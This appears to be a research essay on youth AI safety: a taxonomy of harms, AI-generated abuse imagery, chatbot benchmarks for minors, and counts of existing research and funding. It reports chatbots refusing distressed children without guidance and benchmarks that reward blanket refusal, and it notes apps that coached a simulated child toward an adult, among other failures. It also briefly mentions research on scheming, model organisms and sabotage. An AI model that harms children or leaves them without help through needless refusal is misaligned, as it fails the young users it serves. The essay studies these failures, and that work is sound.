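| Pathway | Who or what causes the harm | Who suffers it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
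| Escalating mutual harm | The young person and the AI system, through prolonged use | The young person | Reliance on a chatbot that deepens over time |
| Harm to oneself | A young person using AI | The same young person | A one-sided attachment to a chatbot character |
| Harm to others | A young person or adult using AI | Another young person | A fake nude image of a classmate |
| Autonomous harm | The AI system, without any such intent from the user | The young person | Sexual messages in an innocent conversation |

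The pathways help show who would have to act differently, but they don't match the six groups one to one. Privacy harm, for instance, can come from a system that leaks data or from a person who uses AI to expose someone else.

The number 84 doesn't measure how common or serious the harms are. All the first-hand conversations come from 11 people, some of whom may have been adults, and most of the material is in English. The boundary of the problem is also loose in places. One example of misuse is a Russian disinformation campaign about Ukrainian leaders, which could mislead teenagers but was almost certainly not aimed at them.

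Other researchers have divided the same subject differently. *YouthSafe* (2025) keeps the six groups but lists 91 risks. Saha and colleagues had to add categories, including one for children's control over the systems that affect them, because some of the studies they reviewed didn't fit the existing ones. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) began with five guides from three child-safety and psychology organisations, checked them against 90 incidents, and arrived at six different groups, one of which is education. Yu and colleagues instead put a student who relies on ChatGPT for every essay under mental wellbeing, and academic cheating under misuse, along with fake nude images.

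Such groupings work well as checklists, but estimates require grouping harms that have similar causes and that similar people work on. Researchers can divide youth safety by what would have to change to prevent the harm: an offender's ability to use AI against a child, a chatbot's replies to a child, or the way children use AI as they learn and grow up.

### Sexual exploitation using AI

The most direct victims are the children the images depict. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe offenders making new images of past abuse victims, and sexual images of children who have never been abused. Other offenders use fake images to blackmail children for money or real sexual images. Children who appear in no AI image can also suffer if police take longer to reach them because they must first work out which images show a real child.

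The people responsible include adults with a sexual interest in children, criminals who want money, people who sell images or specially trained models, and other teenagers. These groups need different responses. A school programme might discourage a 14-year-old from "nudifying" a classmate's photograph, but it won't stop an extortion gang.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of harm, two of which are harder to measure. AI images may make abuse seem normal and may lead some users towards worse offences. The evidence for these effects comes largely from studies of people who used earlier kinds of abuse material, and a link between heavier use and contact with children does not show which caused the other. An estimate should therefore list these effects separately from the harm to identifiable victims, so readers who doubt them can leave them out.

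Criminologists, child-protection workers, lawyers and forensic scientists already study this area. Much of the practical work happens outside universities. Kale and colleagues describe how hotlines lawfully store abuse material and share its digital fingerprints, which AI companies use to find copies. Research on extortion overlaps with research on online fraud because some criminals do both.

Part of the problem also affects adults. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares child abuse images with sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. The same software can produce both, so research on blocking nudifying tools should count towards both problems. Legally, however, an image of an adult falls into the second category only if it shows a real, identifiable person who did not consent, whereas a child's consent is irrelevant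 and in some places the child need not be real.

The legal boundary also differs between countries. Mai and colleagues explain that the law in England and Wales covers even cartoons of child sexual abuse. In the United States, a 2002 Supreme Court ruling protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. Anyone who bases an estimate on "illegal images" therefore has to say which country's law they are using.

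### Harmful conversations between minors and chatbots

In youth safety, the person harmed is usually the child or teenager in the conversation, although a chatbot that encourages violence can also endanger someone else. There is often no offender. The harm comes from the chatbot's replies, from a company's decision to make it warm and always available, and sometimes from distress the teenager already felt. Youth safety covers a chatbot that starts a sexual role play with a minor, but an adult's use of a chatbot to write grooming messages belongs under exploitation.

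It is less obvious what to do when a chatbot fails to help with harm that someone else caused. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 risk categories from 17 lists that companies and researchers use to judge AI safety. Of the 144 defined clearly enough to classify, 104 describe what a model produces and 25 describe what a user intends. The remaining 15 deal with the user's condition or the effect on the user, but none covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

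Egal and Taskin then wrote five such messages and sent them to six chatbots. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test was small, but it shows how a reply can fail a child without containing anything on a list of harmful outputs. Researchers have given the issue some attention. Arif and colleagues analysed 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them, and only 31% clearly recommended a safe adult who was not involved.

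Such failures count as youth safety under the definition used here, "harm involving AI", but would not count under "harm caused by AI". The estimate should still include only the extra harm that results from the missed chance to help. The abuse itself is part of a much larger problem, and including all of it would repeat the vaccination error.

Clinical psychologists, suicide-prevention specialists and researchers in human-computer interaction already study these conversations or the problems behind them. Adults also become dependent on chatbots, receive bad medical advice and have suicidal thoughts. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFE-Teen* that most mental-health research on longer chatbot conversations is about adults in crisis. Some of it will apply to teenagers, but teenagers often hide problems for fear that a professional will tell their parents, and they may depend on the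 adult who is harming them. An estimate of existing work should therefore count the adult research only in part.

### Effects on learning and development

A chatbot can give a correct, polite answer and still leave a child worse off, because the child skipped the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Saha and colleagues reviewed studies in which children copied AI-written stories or asked for complete solutions before trying a problem themselves. Classmates can lose out too. Some children went quiet when others used AI answers to dismiss them, and quieter students asked their teachers even fewer questions.

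In these cases, harm can occur even when nobody intends it and the AI system works exactly as its developer planned. The outcome also depends on choices by children, parents, teachers, schools and developers, so it is hard to say what counts as a failure. Kong tested three safety filters on 65 "unsafe" education requests, 37 of which involved academic dishonesty, and the filters missed about half. But blocking a request for exam answers doesn't necessarily help anyone learn, and Kong acknowledges that vague definitions of unsafe content remain a problem.

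Kong also describes education as less studied in earlier safety evaluations. This claim is only about AI safety tests. But education researchers and developmental psychologists also study how technology affects learning, and a search of computing conferences will miss much of their work. Saha and colleagues searched eight computing venues, and 71 of the 100 studies they kept came from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

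Adults can also rely on AI so much that their skills fade, but a child who relies on it that much may never develop those skills. Studies of adult workers are therefore weak evidence about how AI affects children, especially over many years.

Some harms could fit under two headings. For example, emotional dependence on a chatbot belongs under conversations, while a lasting loss of social skills belongs under development. Whatever rule a researcher chooses, each harm should be counted only once. The three parts don't cover every way AI can harm a child. They leave out some of what Saha and colleagues include, such as privacy breaches and software used in child-welfare decisions.

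### A template for defining the problem

Even "harmful conversations" is too broad for a single project. A narrower question is whether chatbots become less safe as a conversation with a teenager gets longer. Mock and colleagues have already done part of this work, running 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model playing a teenager aged 13 to 17, using scenarios written by clinicians. The conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges of one message and one reply. Arif and colleagues ran similar tests for ages 7 to 11 and found that the quality of replies fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale during a conversation.

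Real conversations can be much longer. One Reddit user in the data from Yu and colleagues said their 14-year-old sister spent more than seven hours in a day on a chatbot service. The template below therefore asks about conversations well beyond 20 exchanges.

| Item | Definition for this question |
|---|---|
| Question | When a teenager shows signs of suicide risk, does a chatbot respond less safely after 100 exchanges than after 10? |
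| People harmed | Users of general-purpose chatbots aged 13 to 17 |
| Cause | Replies that get worse as the conversation gets longer |
| Harm to count | Suicides and injuries that safer late replies would prevent |
| Harm to leave out | Harm from replies that are equally unsafe at the start; sexual content; effects on schoolwork |
| Existing work to count | All tests of long conversations with teenagers, including unpublished company tests; a share of similar work on adults, younger children and how models follow instructions in long conversations |
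| Meaning of "solved" | Replies after 100 exchanges are as safe as replies after 10 |
| Next unit of work | One researcher-year spent extending existing tests beyond 20 exchanges |

A fair test would also need to keep the teenager's behaviour the same at both points. In SAFE-Teen, when simulated teenagers pushed back against a chatbot's refusal, failures to keep safe limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. If the teenager's behaviour changed between the two points, a researcher could mistake the effect of pushback for the effect of a long conversation.

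The question may still be too narrow. Even when Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, within 20 exchanges. If replies are this poor so early, the extra length of long conversations may account for little of the harm. A researcher could then ask more broadly how chatbots recognise indirect signs of risk at any point in a conversation. That question would cover more harm, but also all the existing research on recognising suicide risk, so the researcher would have to count both again.

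## Counting the research already done in AI safety

Coverage is the amount of research already done or funded on a problem. Neglectedness depends on coverage, which researchers usually measure in papers, people or money. The same topic can look much better covered by one measure than by another. Interpretability, for example, has 657 papers in the 2026 survey of machine-learning conferences, more than any other safety topic. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of the field, lists only about $1.04 million in grants for it. That is about $1,600 per paper, which would hardly pay for a few weeks of a researcher's time. The grant total is so small because it leaves out the salaries that companies and universities pay, as well as money from investors, who put $50 million into a single interpretability start-up, Goodfire.

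Papers are the easiest to count, because anyone can search a database by topic and year. However, a paper comes out well after the work began, and a two-week experiment counts as much as a three-year project. Counting people gets closer to what neglectedness is meant to measure, and it includes unpublished work. But many researchers spend only part of their time on a topic, so whoever is counting has to guess the fraction. Grants are often the earliest sign of new work, but public grant totals mix money promised with money paid, and can include the same dollar twice when one funder passes it to another.

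### The 2026 count of conference papers

The conference survey covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and leaves out only NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Each safety paper then went into one of 17 subdomains and received a score for how central safety was to the paper.

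The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, or 4.2% of the total. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026. Part of this growth came from the conferences accepting more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. But safety's share of papers also rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. It rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

| Subdomain | What researchers study | Papers |
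|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model computes its answers | 657 |
| Alignment training | How to train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | How to resist inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | How to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise work that people can't easily check | 164 |
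| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | How to watch for bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions | 26 |
| Control | How to use a model safely even if it is misaligned | 9 |
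| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to respond | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models built to misbehave so that people can study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Biological dangers involving AI | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests of their own | 2 |

The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers, and the five smallest contain about 1%. The small counts are the least reliable. Each paper could go into only one subdomain, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might be counted as a dangerous-capability evaluation instead of biorisk. Moving five such papers into biorisk would more than double its total, while moving 50 papers out of interpretability would still leave it well ahead of every other subdomain.

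Other searches give different totals. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that a single combined search of the preprint server arXiv found 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, an elevenfold rise. Over the same years the conference count rose 24-fold, from 31 to 744. Both counts show rapid growth, but they would produce very different forecasts.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. They left out papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electricity grids. The same rule could easily exclude a paper on safe chatbots for schools.

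### Why biorisk and child safety look empty

More than three teams may be working on biorisk, despite the count of three papers. Many of the relevant experts work in biology and public health and have little reason to submit to machine-learning conferences. Some findings may also be too dangerous to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a company may have good reason to withhold safety research if the details would help people get around its defences.

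There are signs of biorisk work outside the conference survey. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a guide to one year's research, lists six papers that test models for dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. That is twice as many papers as the conference survey found on biorisk over eight years, even though the guide mostly leaves out misuse. Companies also report such tests in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. An industry fund gave $9.2 million in 2024 and 2025 for tests of biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Biorisk may still be neglected, but finding out would mean counting the people who work on it in biosecurity institutes, government laboratories and company teams.

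Child safety is not one of the 17 subdomains, so the table would show no papers on it even if the conferences had accepted hundreds. A paper on protecting teenagers from harmful replies might be among the 199 on safeguards or the 286 on red-teaming. If the language model classified it as mainly about ethics or reliability, it would not be among the 2,328.

The survey's data are public, so a researcher can search the titles for words such as "child", "minor" and "teen" without relying on the categories. This would still miss research on human-computer interaction, which appears mainly at other conferences. It is worth checking that the classification had a category for the work before treating a count of zero as a gap in the research.

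### What AI companies publish

Companies employ many safety researchers, so a company team may already be working on a question that universities have ignored. In the conference survey, Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51.

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers from these three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept a paper if it could help make large-scale accidents or misuse of AI systems less likely, and if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked at the company. They found 80 papers and sorted them by title and abstract, using a language model as a check. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only one was about model organisms, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety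 or control.

A count of published papers doesn't show whether companies are ignoring a topic or keeping their work on it private. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Companies have little incentive to work on model organisms, because deliberately building a deceptive model may alarm the public, encourage new regulation and make the company easier to sue for negligence later. Delaney and colleagues concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (new kinds of AI system that would be safer from the outset) might progress slowly without outside help.

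That forecast has held up poorly for model organisms. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists several later studies, including Anthropic's work on sabotage in October 2024 and its stress test of 16 models in June 2025. Multi-agent safety has also attracted company money, with Google DeepMind joining other funders in 2026 in a call for research worth up to $10 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 2024 study is now mainly useful as history and as a method, because the gaps it found may since have closed.

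It also shows how easily a count can go wrong. A bug in the code excluded some relevant papers from the first version, which Delaney and colleagues then corrected. After the correction, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy checked the data on the area he knew best. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), he estimated that about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output was missing and said two papers were mislabelled.

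Delaney replied that a language model had suggested the two labels and the team had changed them in its final version. But the count did leave out papers. Conmy listed five, two of which count only under a broad definition of interpretability. The search had missed most of them because their titles lacked the chosen keywords and the company's website did not link to them. Adding all five would have raised the interpretability total from 19 to 24.

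In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked how much research deals with AI products once people are using them. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six US universities. A language model classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for terms about high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive or persuasive features. They split the credit for each joint paper among its institutions in proportion to how many of the authors came from each. By this measure, only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with a high-risk area.

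Very few papers studied effects on users' behaviour, the equivalent of 6 from companies and 16 from universities. Strauss and colleagues report that none covered addiction or how users form relationships with chatbots. By then, lawsuits had accused the chatbot company Character.AI of encouraging self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with its characters.

This is reasonable evidence of a gap at those 11 institutions, but weaker evidence about research as a whole. The search terms Strauss and colleagues give for behaviour include "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), but not "companion", "attachment" or "loneliness". Their terms for medicine include "hospital" and "clinician", but not "suicide" or "therapy". The search could therefore have missed a paper about lonely teenagers and companion chatbots, even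 one from those 11 institutions. It also excluded system cards and everything published after March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of the shortage. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could reduce sales or help someone sue. Outside researchers would publish such evidence but can't get the records. In that case, a funder may achieve more by negotiating access to data than by paying for more researchers.

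### Counting staff and funding

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work on AI safety, counting two half-time staff as one person. About 600 do technical research, and the other 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The figures come from lists of organisations. The author made an "intuitive guess" at the number of staff in each one after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work.

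Readers have since suggested that some of the figures are too low and others too high. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that the figures for past years had risen since the author's 2022 estimate. If the same thing happened again, the true technical figure would be between 900 and 1,200, or 50–100% higher than estimated. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. In a separate discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader objected that some of the policy institutes work on much more than AI safety, and the author agreed that some figures might be too high.

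The choice of which organisations to count matters more than any of these corrections. In the conference survey, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 were linked to a listed safety organisation or funder, but most of those from 2026 were not. Most of the growth in published research has therefore come from people whom a list of specialist organisations would largely miss. The 2025 lists also leave out Common Sense Media and other groups that specialise in protecting children, so the figure of 1,100 is a poor guide to how many people work on youth safety.

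Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. If technical staff kept growing by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%, as in the 2025 analysis, the total would now be around 1,400. Growth may well have been faster. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, though not all will stay in the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds newcomers, grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months, according to Manifund.

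Some apparent growth comes only from a change of definition. The 2025 analysis lists 15 people at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Manifund's figure for late 2026 is 75, which includes the 43 people on AI teams and a share of the staff in operations, communications and partnerships.

Funding figures are more up to date. Manifund, itself a funder, tracks what the main philanthropic funders give and last updated its figures on November 1, 2026.

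| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

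These rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The true increase is probably smaller. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gives through another.

Several of the 2026 figures are also plans. Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million of grants for 2026 by the time of the update, though they omit at least one very large grant. Planned funding may never be paid out. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022 but paid only $18.7 million to named AI safety projects before FTX collapsed, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

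The table leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so total spending is higher. Even so, the increase is large enough that an estimate based on 2025 budgets could make AI safety as a whole look about twice as neglected as it now is. But a narrow question within the field may have received none of the new money.

### How to search for existing work

Field-wide totals are too coarse to show whether a particular question is neglected, so each question needs its own search. The steps below use the earlier template's question of whether chatbots respond less safely to suicidal teenagers late in a long conversation.

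1. List synonyms before searching. Papers may call teenagers "adolescents", "minors", "youth" or "young people", and may call a long conversation "multi-turn", "extended" or "long-context". Search for the combinations and remove duplicates, since one paper can match several of them. Read a sample of the results as well, because some words are too broad. In the search for *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the word "interpretability" on its own brought in papers from across machine learning.

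2. Search other disciplines. Clinical psychologists and suicide-prevention specialists publish in medical and psychological journals, which PubMed and PsycINFO cover. The ACM Digital Library is a better place to look for human-computer interaction. Include the studies of adults that the template counts in part.

3. Include preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. For each relevant paper, look at the work it cites and at later work that cites it. This can turn up research that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same idea on a large scale when it mapped AI safety by grouping papers according to their citations.

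4. Look for unpublished company work. System cards, job advertisements and talks by staff may mention it. Then consider the company's incentives, as Delaney and colleagues did. A company facing lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm has strong reasons to test long conversations and few reasons to publish bad results. It is safer to assume that some private work exists and enter it as a range than to enter zero.

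5. Read funders' grant lists and calls for proposals, which can reveal projects that have not yet produced a paper. Note whether each sum is a plan, a commitment or a payment. A project's absence from these lists is weak evidence that nobody is paying for it. For example, the OpenAI Foundation includes AI's impact on young people among its priorities, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of the "AI resilience" grants it was finalising in June.

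6. Estimate the growth rate by running the same search for each year. The relevant figure is the coverage when the project will finish. If a topic has 10 papers and the number doubles every year, a student who starts a two-year project today will publish into a field of 40. Such growth is possible, since the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025.

7. Convert the results into a common unit. Suppose the search finds 12 papers from the past year, each with five authors who spent a fifth of their time on it. That makes 12 researcher-years. If company teams might add between 3 and 12 more, the estimate becomes 15 to 24 researcher-years, and both ends of the range should go into the calculation.

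8. Check anything that an AI tool contributes. *Methodology*, which explains how a team compiled the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, reports that automated searches left systematic gaps, so people had to go through the links by hand. The team also asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Errors still got through. In a comment on the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, one group complained that its entry listed papers with invented titles.

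9. Send the list to someone who works in the area. Ask what is missing, who is about to publish and what people have tried without success. Failed projects often leave no paper behind, so this may be the only way to learn that an apparently untouched question has already defeated several teams.

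## How much research on youth safety exists

Benchmarks are the easiest research on youth safety to find. Researchers have published at least a dozen since March 2025, and most of them test how chatbots reply to children. Funding began in May 2026, when a new institute opened, and AI companies pledged more in November. Short conversations with simulated children now get plenty of attention, but hardly anyone studies how months of AI use affect real children.

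### Benchmarks for children and teenagers

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), one of the earliest youth safety benchmarks, began with an analysis of 26,525 messages to a chatbot that several teachers used in class. Pupils asked about sex, stabbing classmates and pickpocketing a teacher, and one asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Khoo and colleagues, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, then wrote 299 questions of the kind a child might ask and put them to six models. An AI judge recorded only whether each model refused.

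Later teams covered more ages and more kinds of risk. In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) rewrote 200 harmful prompts from tests designed for adults to suit ages 7–12 and 13–17. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* used AI models to play children at four stages of development. In *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts for ages 0 to 18.

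The SproutBench results warrant caution. Xing and colleagues describe 200 adapted prompts and 683 new ones, which add up to only 883. They also say in one place that an AI model scored the replies and in another that child psychologists did, which would have required the psychologists to read about 60,000 replies.

Four other benchmarks are more informative. *YouthSafe* tests the filters that scan conversations for risk, not the chatbots. Its score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of risky exchanges that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Existing filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73. The team's own filter scored 0.88, but it was trained on conversations from the same collection as the test, so it may do worse on others.

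KORA, an independent testing project, has run the broadest comparison of models. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. KORA ran each test twice, and telling models the child's age raised every model's score, by 26 points on average. Arif and colleagues found the same pattern in KIDBench, a May 2026 benchmark with different questions and a different judge. Even a hint that the speaker was a child raised scores by 0.89 points on its five-point scale. Models evidently can treat children more carefully, but often don't by default.

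KORA later tested 11 finished apps for *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, using an AI model that posed as a child in 1,144 conversations. Seven apps coached the simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a full name, home address and school routine without giving any warning.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tests for risks that come before obvious abuse. Only 4 of its 12 categories concern a child using the model. The other 8 concern someone who wants help to harm a child, for instance by imitating a child's voice. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4, although the newer GPT-5.5 did much better.

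| Benchmark | Test material | Ages | Who graded | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YouthSafe* | 12,449 short exchanges, 3,999 of them real | Mostly teenagers, some aged 18–21 | Researchers, with AI help | At least 5 existing filters | Scores of 0.09 to 0.73 out of 1 |
| KORA, app test | 1,144 simulated conversations | 10–17 | An AI judge | 11 apps | 47% of conversations failed |
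| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 500 single prompts | Minors, with no fixed age bands | Three AI judges, tuned to match parents and a clinical psychologist | 7 models | Models failed on 2.3% to 58% of prompts |
| Arif and colleagues | 500 single questions and 100 scenarios of five exchanges | 7–11 | An AI judge | 13 models | Scores rose as the child's age became clearer |

A model's rank depends on what the benchmark covers. GPT-5.4 ranked near the top for online safety on KORA but last on CAREBench, mainly because it helped people who posed as scammers, groomers or impostors. A parent would learn little from the CAREBench result about how a chatbot will treat a lonely child.

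### What the scores leave out

The benchmarks differ on what counts as a good reply. One MinorBench category includes a prompt from a child who feels useless and asks how to punish themselves. Khoo and colleagues count a reply that says only that the model can't help as a success. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a fake model that answered every prompt with a one-sentence refusal, and their judges accepted 99.9% of its replies. Yet Arif and colleagues count refusal without guidance as a failure, and found it in 84% of replies about self-harm and mental health when nothing showed that the user was a child.

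A company could therefore improve its score on two of these benchmarks by making its chatbot leave children in distress without help. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, asked child-safety practitioners to judge chatbot replies to young people. They conclude that existing tests rely on untested assumptions about good replies, including that refusing is safe, and can miss replies that cause harm in practice. Most benchmarks also contain few or no harmless questions, so they can't show whether a model has become too cautious to be useful.

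When two parents rated the same CAREBench replies, they agreed on 78% of them. The AI judges agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other, which supports using AI judges for large tests. This agreement doesn't show that either the judges or the parents know what helps a child. Arif and colleagues had psychology specialists review their questions and scoring rules, but did not compare the judge's scores with experts' scores.

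Real conversations between young people and AI are scarce in this research. The real exchanges in *YouthSafe* come from 344 conversations shared by 15 people in the United States, four of whom were adults. These are probably the same 344 chat logs that Yu and colleagues used for their list of 84 risks, in which case the two studies are not independent evidence. The participants chose which conversations to share, and a teenager is likely to hold back the most private ones, which may include the most dangerous. *AICompanionBench* (2026) labels real conversations between people and AI companions, but does not focus on minors.

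Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymous usage records, which could show when children become distressed and how their reliance on AI changes over time. Khoo and colleagues took the messages they studied from a classroom chatbot, so schools and governments may be another source of data.

No benchmark covers long use, either. Arif and colleagues stop after 5 exchanges, and the longest conversations in Mock and colleagues' SAFE-Teen last 20. KORA acknowledges that short conversations can't reveal an attachment that builds over weeks. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing*, which builds on KORA's software, says a later test will follow how conversations develop.

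*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a risk can build up in just four exchanges. The model that did best in longer conversations gave risky help in 60% of those where a user first built a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. This figure is rough because the benchmark has only ten such conversations.

That benchmark is also one of the few in a language other than English. Its 715 single prompts cover Chinese customs and institutions, such as paying livestream performers and teachers' contact with guardians. All 13 models gave risky replies to more than half of the prompts about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores were lowest in Urdu. Some stronger models did as well in Urdu as in English, but several small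 models did especially badly, so English results are a poor guide to how safe a small model is in Urdu.

Another gap is research on how chatbots respond when a child reveals that someone else is hurting them. Egal and Taskin point out that KORA has a category for harm and neglect at home, but defines it by what the model must not say. In their own small test, all six chatbots recognised the danger when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, but all six did worse when a child mentioned harm at home in passing during homework. In KORA's app test, 8 of the 11 apps gave a child who wanted to report abuse no real way to reach an authority.

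None of these benchmarks compares scores with what later happened to children. A better score may well mean less harm, especially when the failure is as obvious as helping a groomer, but the link between scores and harm is a guess for emotional dependence or learning.

### Whether to build another benchmark

Another set of English prompts for short conversations with simulated children would add little, because several teams have already shown that models often fail such tests and do better when they know the user's age. The best models also fail some of these tests so rarely that they leave few failures to study. Claude Fable 5 had a 2.3% failure rate on CAREBench, although it failed 26% of the prompts in which a child uses the model as a therapist.

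Repeating the existing tests is more useful, because newer models are not always safer. Herlin reports that OpenAI's scores rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. But this maintenance needs a steady budget and perhaps a few staff, not a new team with a new set of prompts.

The most valuable new research would test how well benchmark scores measure young people's safety. Researchers could ask child psychologists and social workers to grade replies that benchmarks have already scored, then look for the kinds of reply where their grades differ from the benchmark scores. They could also check whether the apps with the worst scores do the most harm to their young users, though that would require data from companies, schools or families.

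Governments may soon need this evidence. France, Spain, Kenya and Australia lead a coalition that wants AI systems offering benefits to children to eventually need approval before release, according to El Balad's Arabic report on the coalition's road map (2026). It is now trying to develop the shared databases and test methods that approval would require. If regulators adopt a test that rewards blanket refusal, companies will have a legal reason to build chatbots that refuse.

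### Institutions and money

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which opened in May 2026, has the largest known budget, the $20 million a year that Duffy reported. Common Sense Media (2026), which runs the Institute, plans to set safety standards, test products, publish the results and build open tests that companies can run themselves. The Institute will also study young people's development and run public education campaigns, so only part of the budget pays for research.

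The Youth AI Safety Institute's method differs from that of most benchmarks. Its *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* describes staff setting up accounts for a specific age and holding the conversations by hand. This gets closer to what a teenager would see than sending prompts straight to a model, but an assessment can take weeks, and the company may change the product before it is finished.

OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published on November 12, 2026, announces a $2 million pledge to the coalition's research network. The money will help researchers develop tools for measuring the risks and benefits of AI for children. OpenAI also signed the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children at that week's Paris Peace Forum. Signatory companies promise to make products safe by default and suit them to children's stages of development. The charter also bans tools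 from creating sexual images of children and sets up a research programme. The charter is not binding, as La Gazette France's *IA générative* points out.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations pledged a total of €8 million ($8.9 million), according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026). OpenAI's $2 million is probably part of this, so adding the two would count it twice. Neither announcement gives the number of years the money has to cover.

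Work on sexual exploitation gets money from other sources. Malay Mail's *Tech players announce launch of safety tools for AI* (2025) describes ROOST, a foundation that raised $27 million for its first four years and builds free software for online safety, including tools to detect and report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). There seems to be no public figure for what hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States spend on research into AI.

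Public money is just as hard to total. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of KIDBench, alongside OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Singapore's government paid the MinorBench team. Grants to education and psychology departments for work on children's use of AI may not mention safety.

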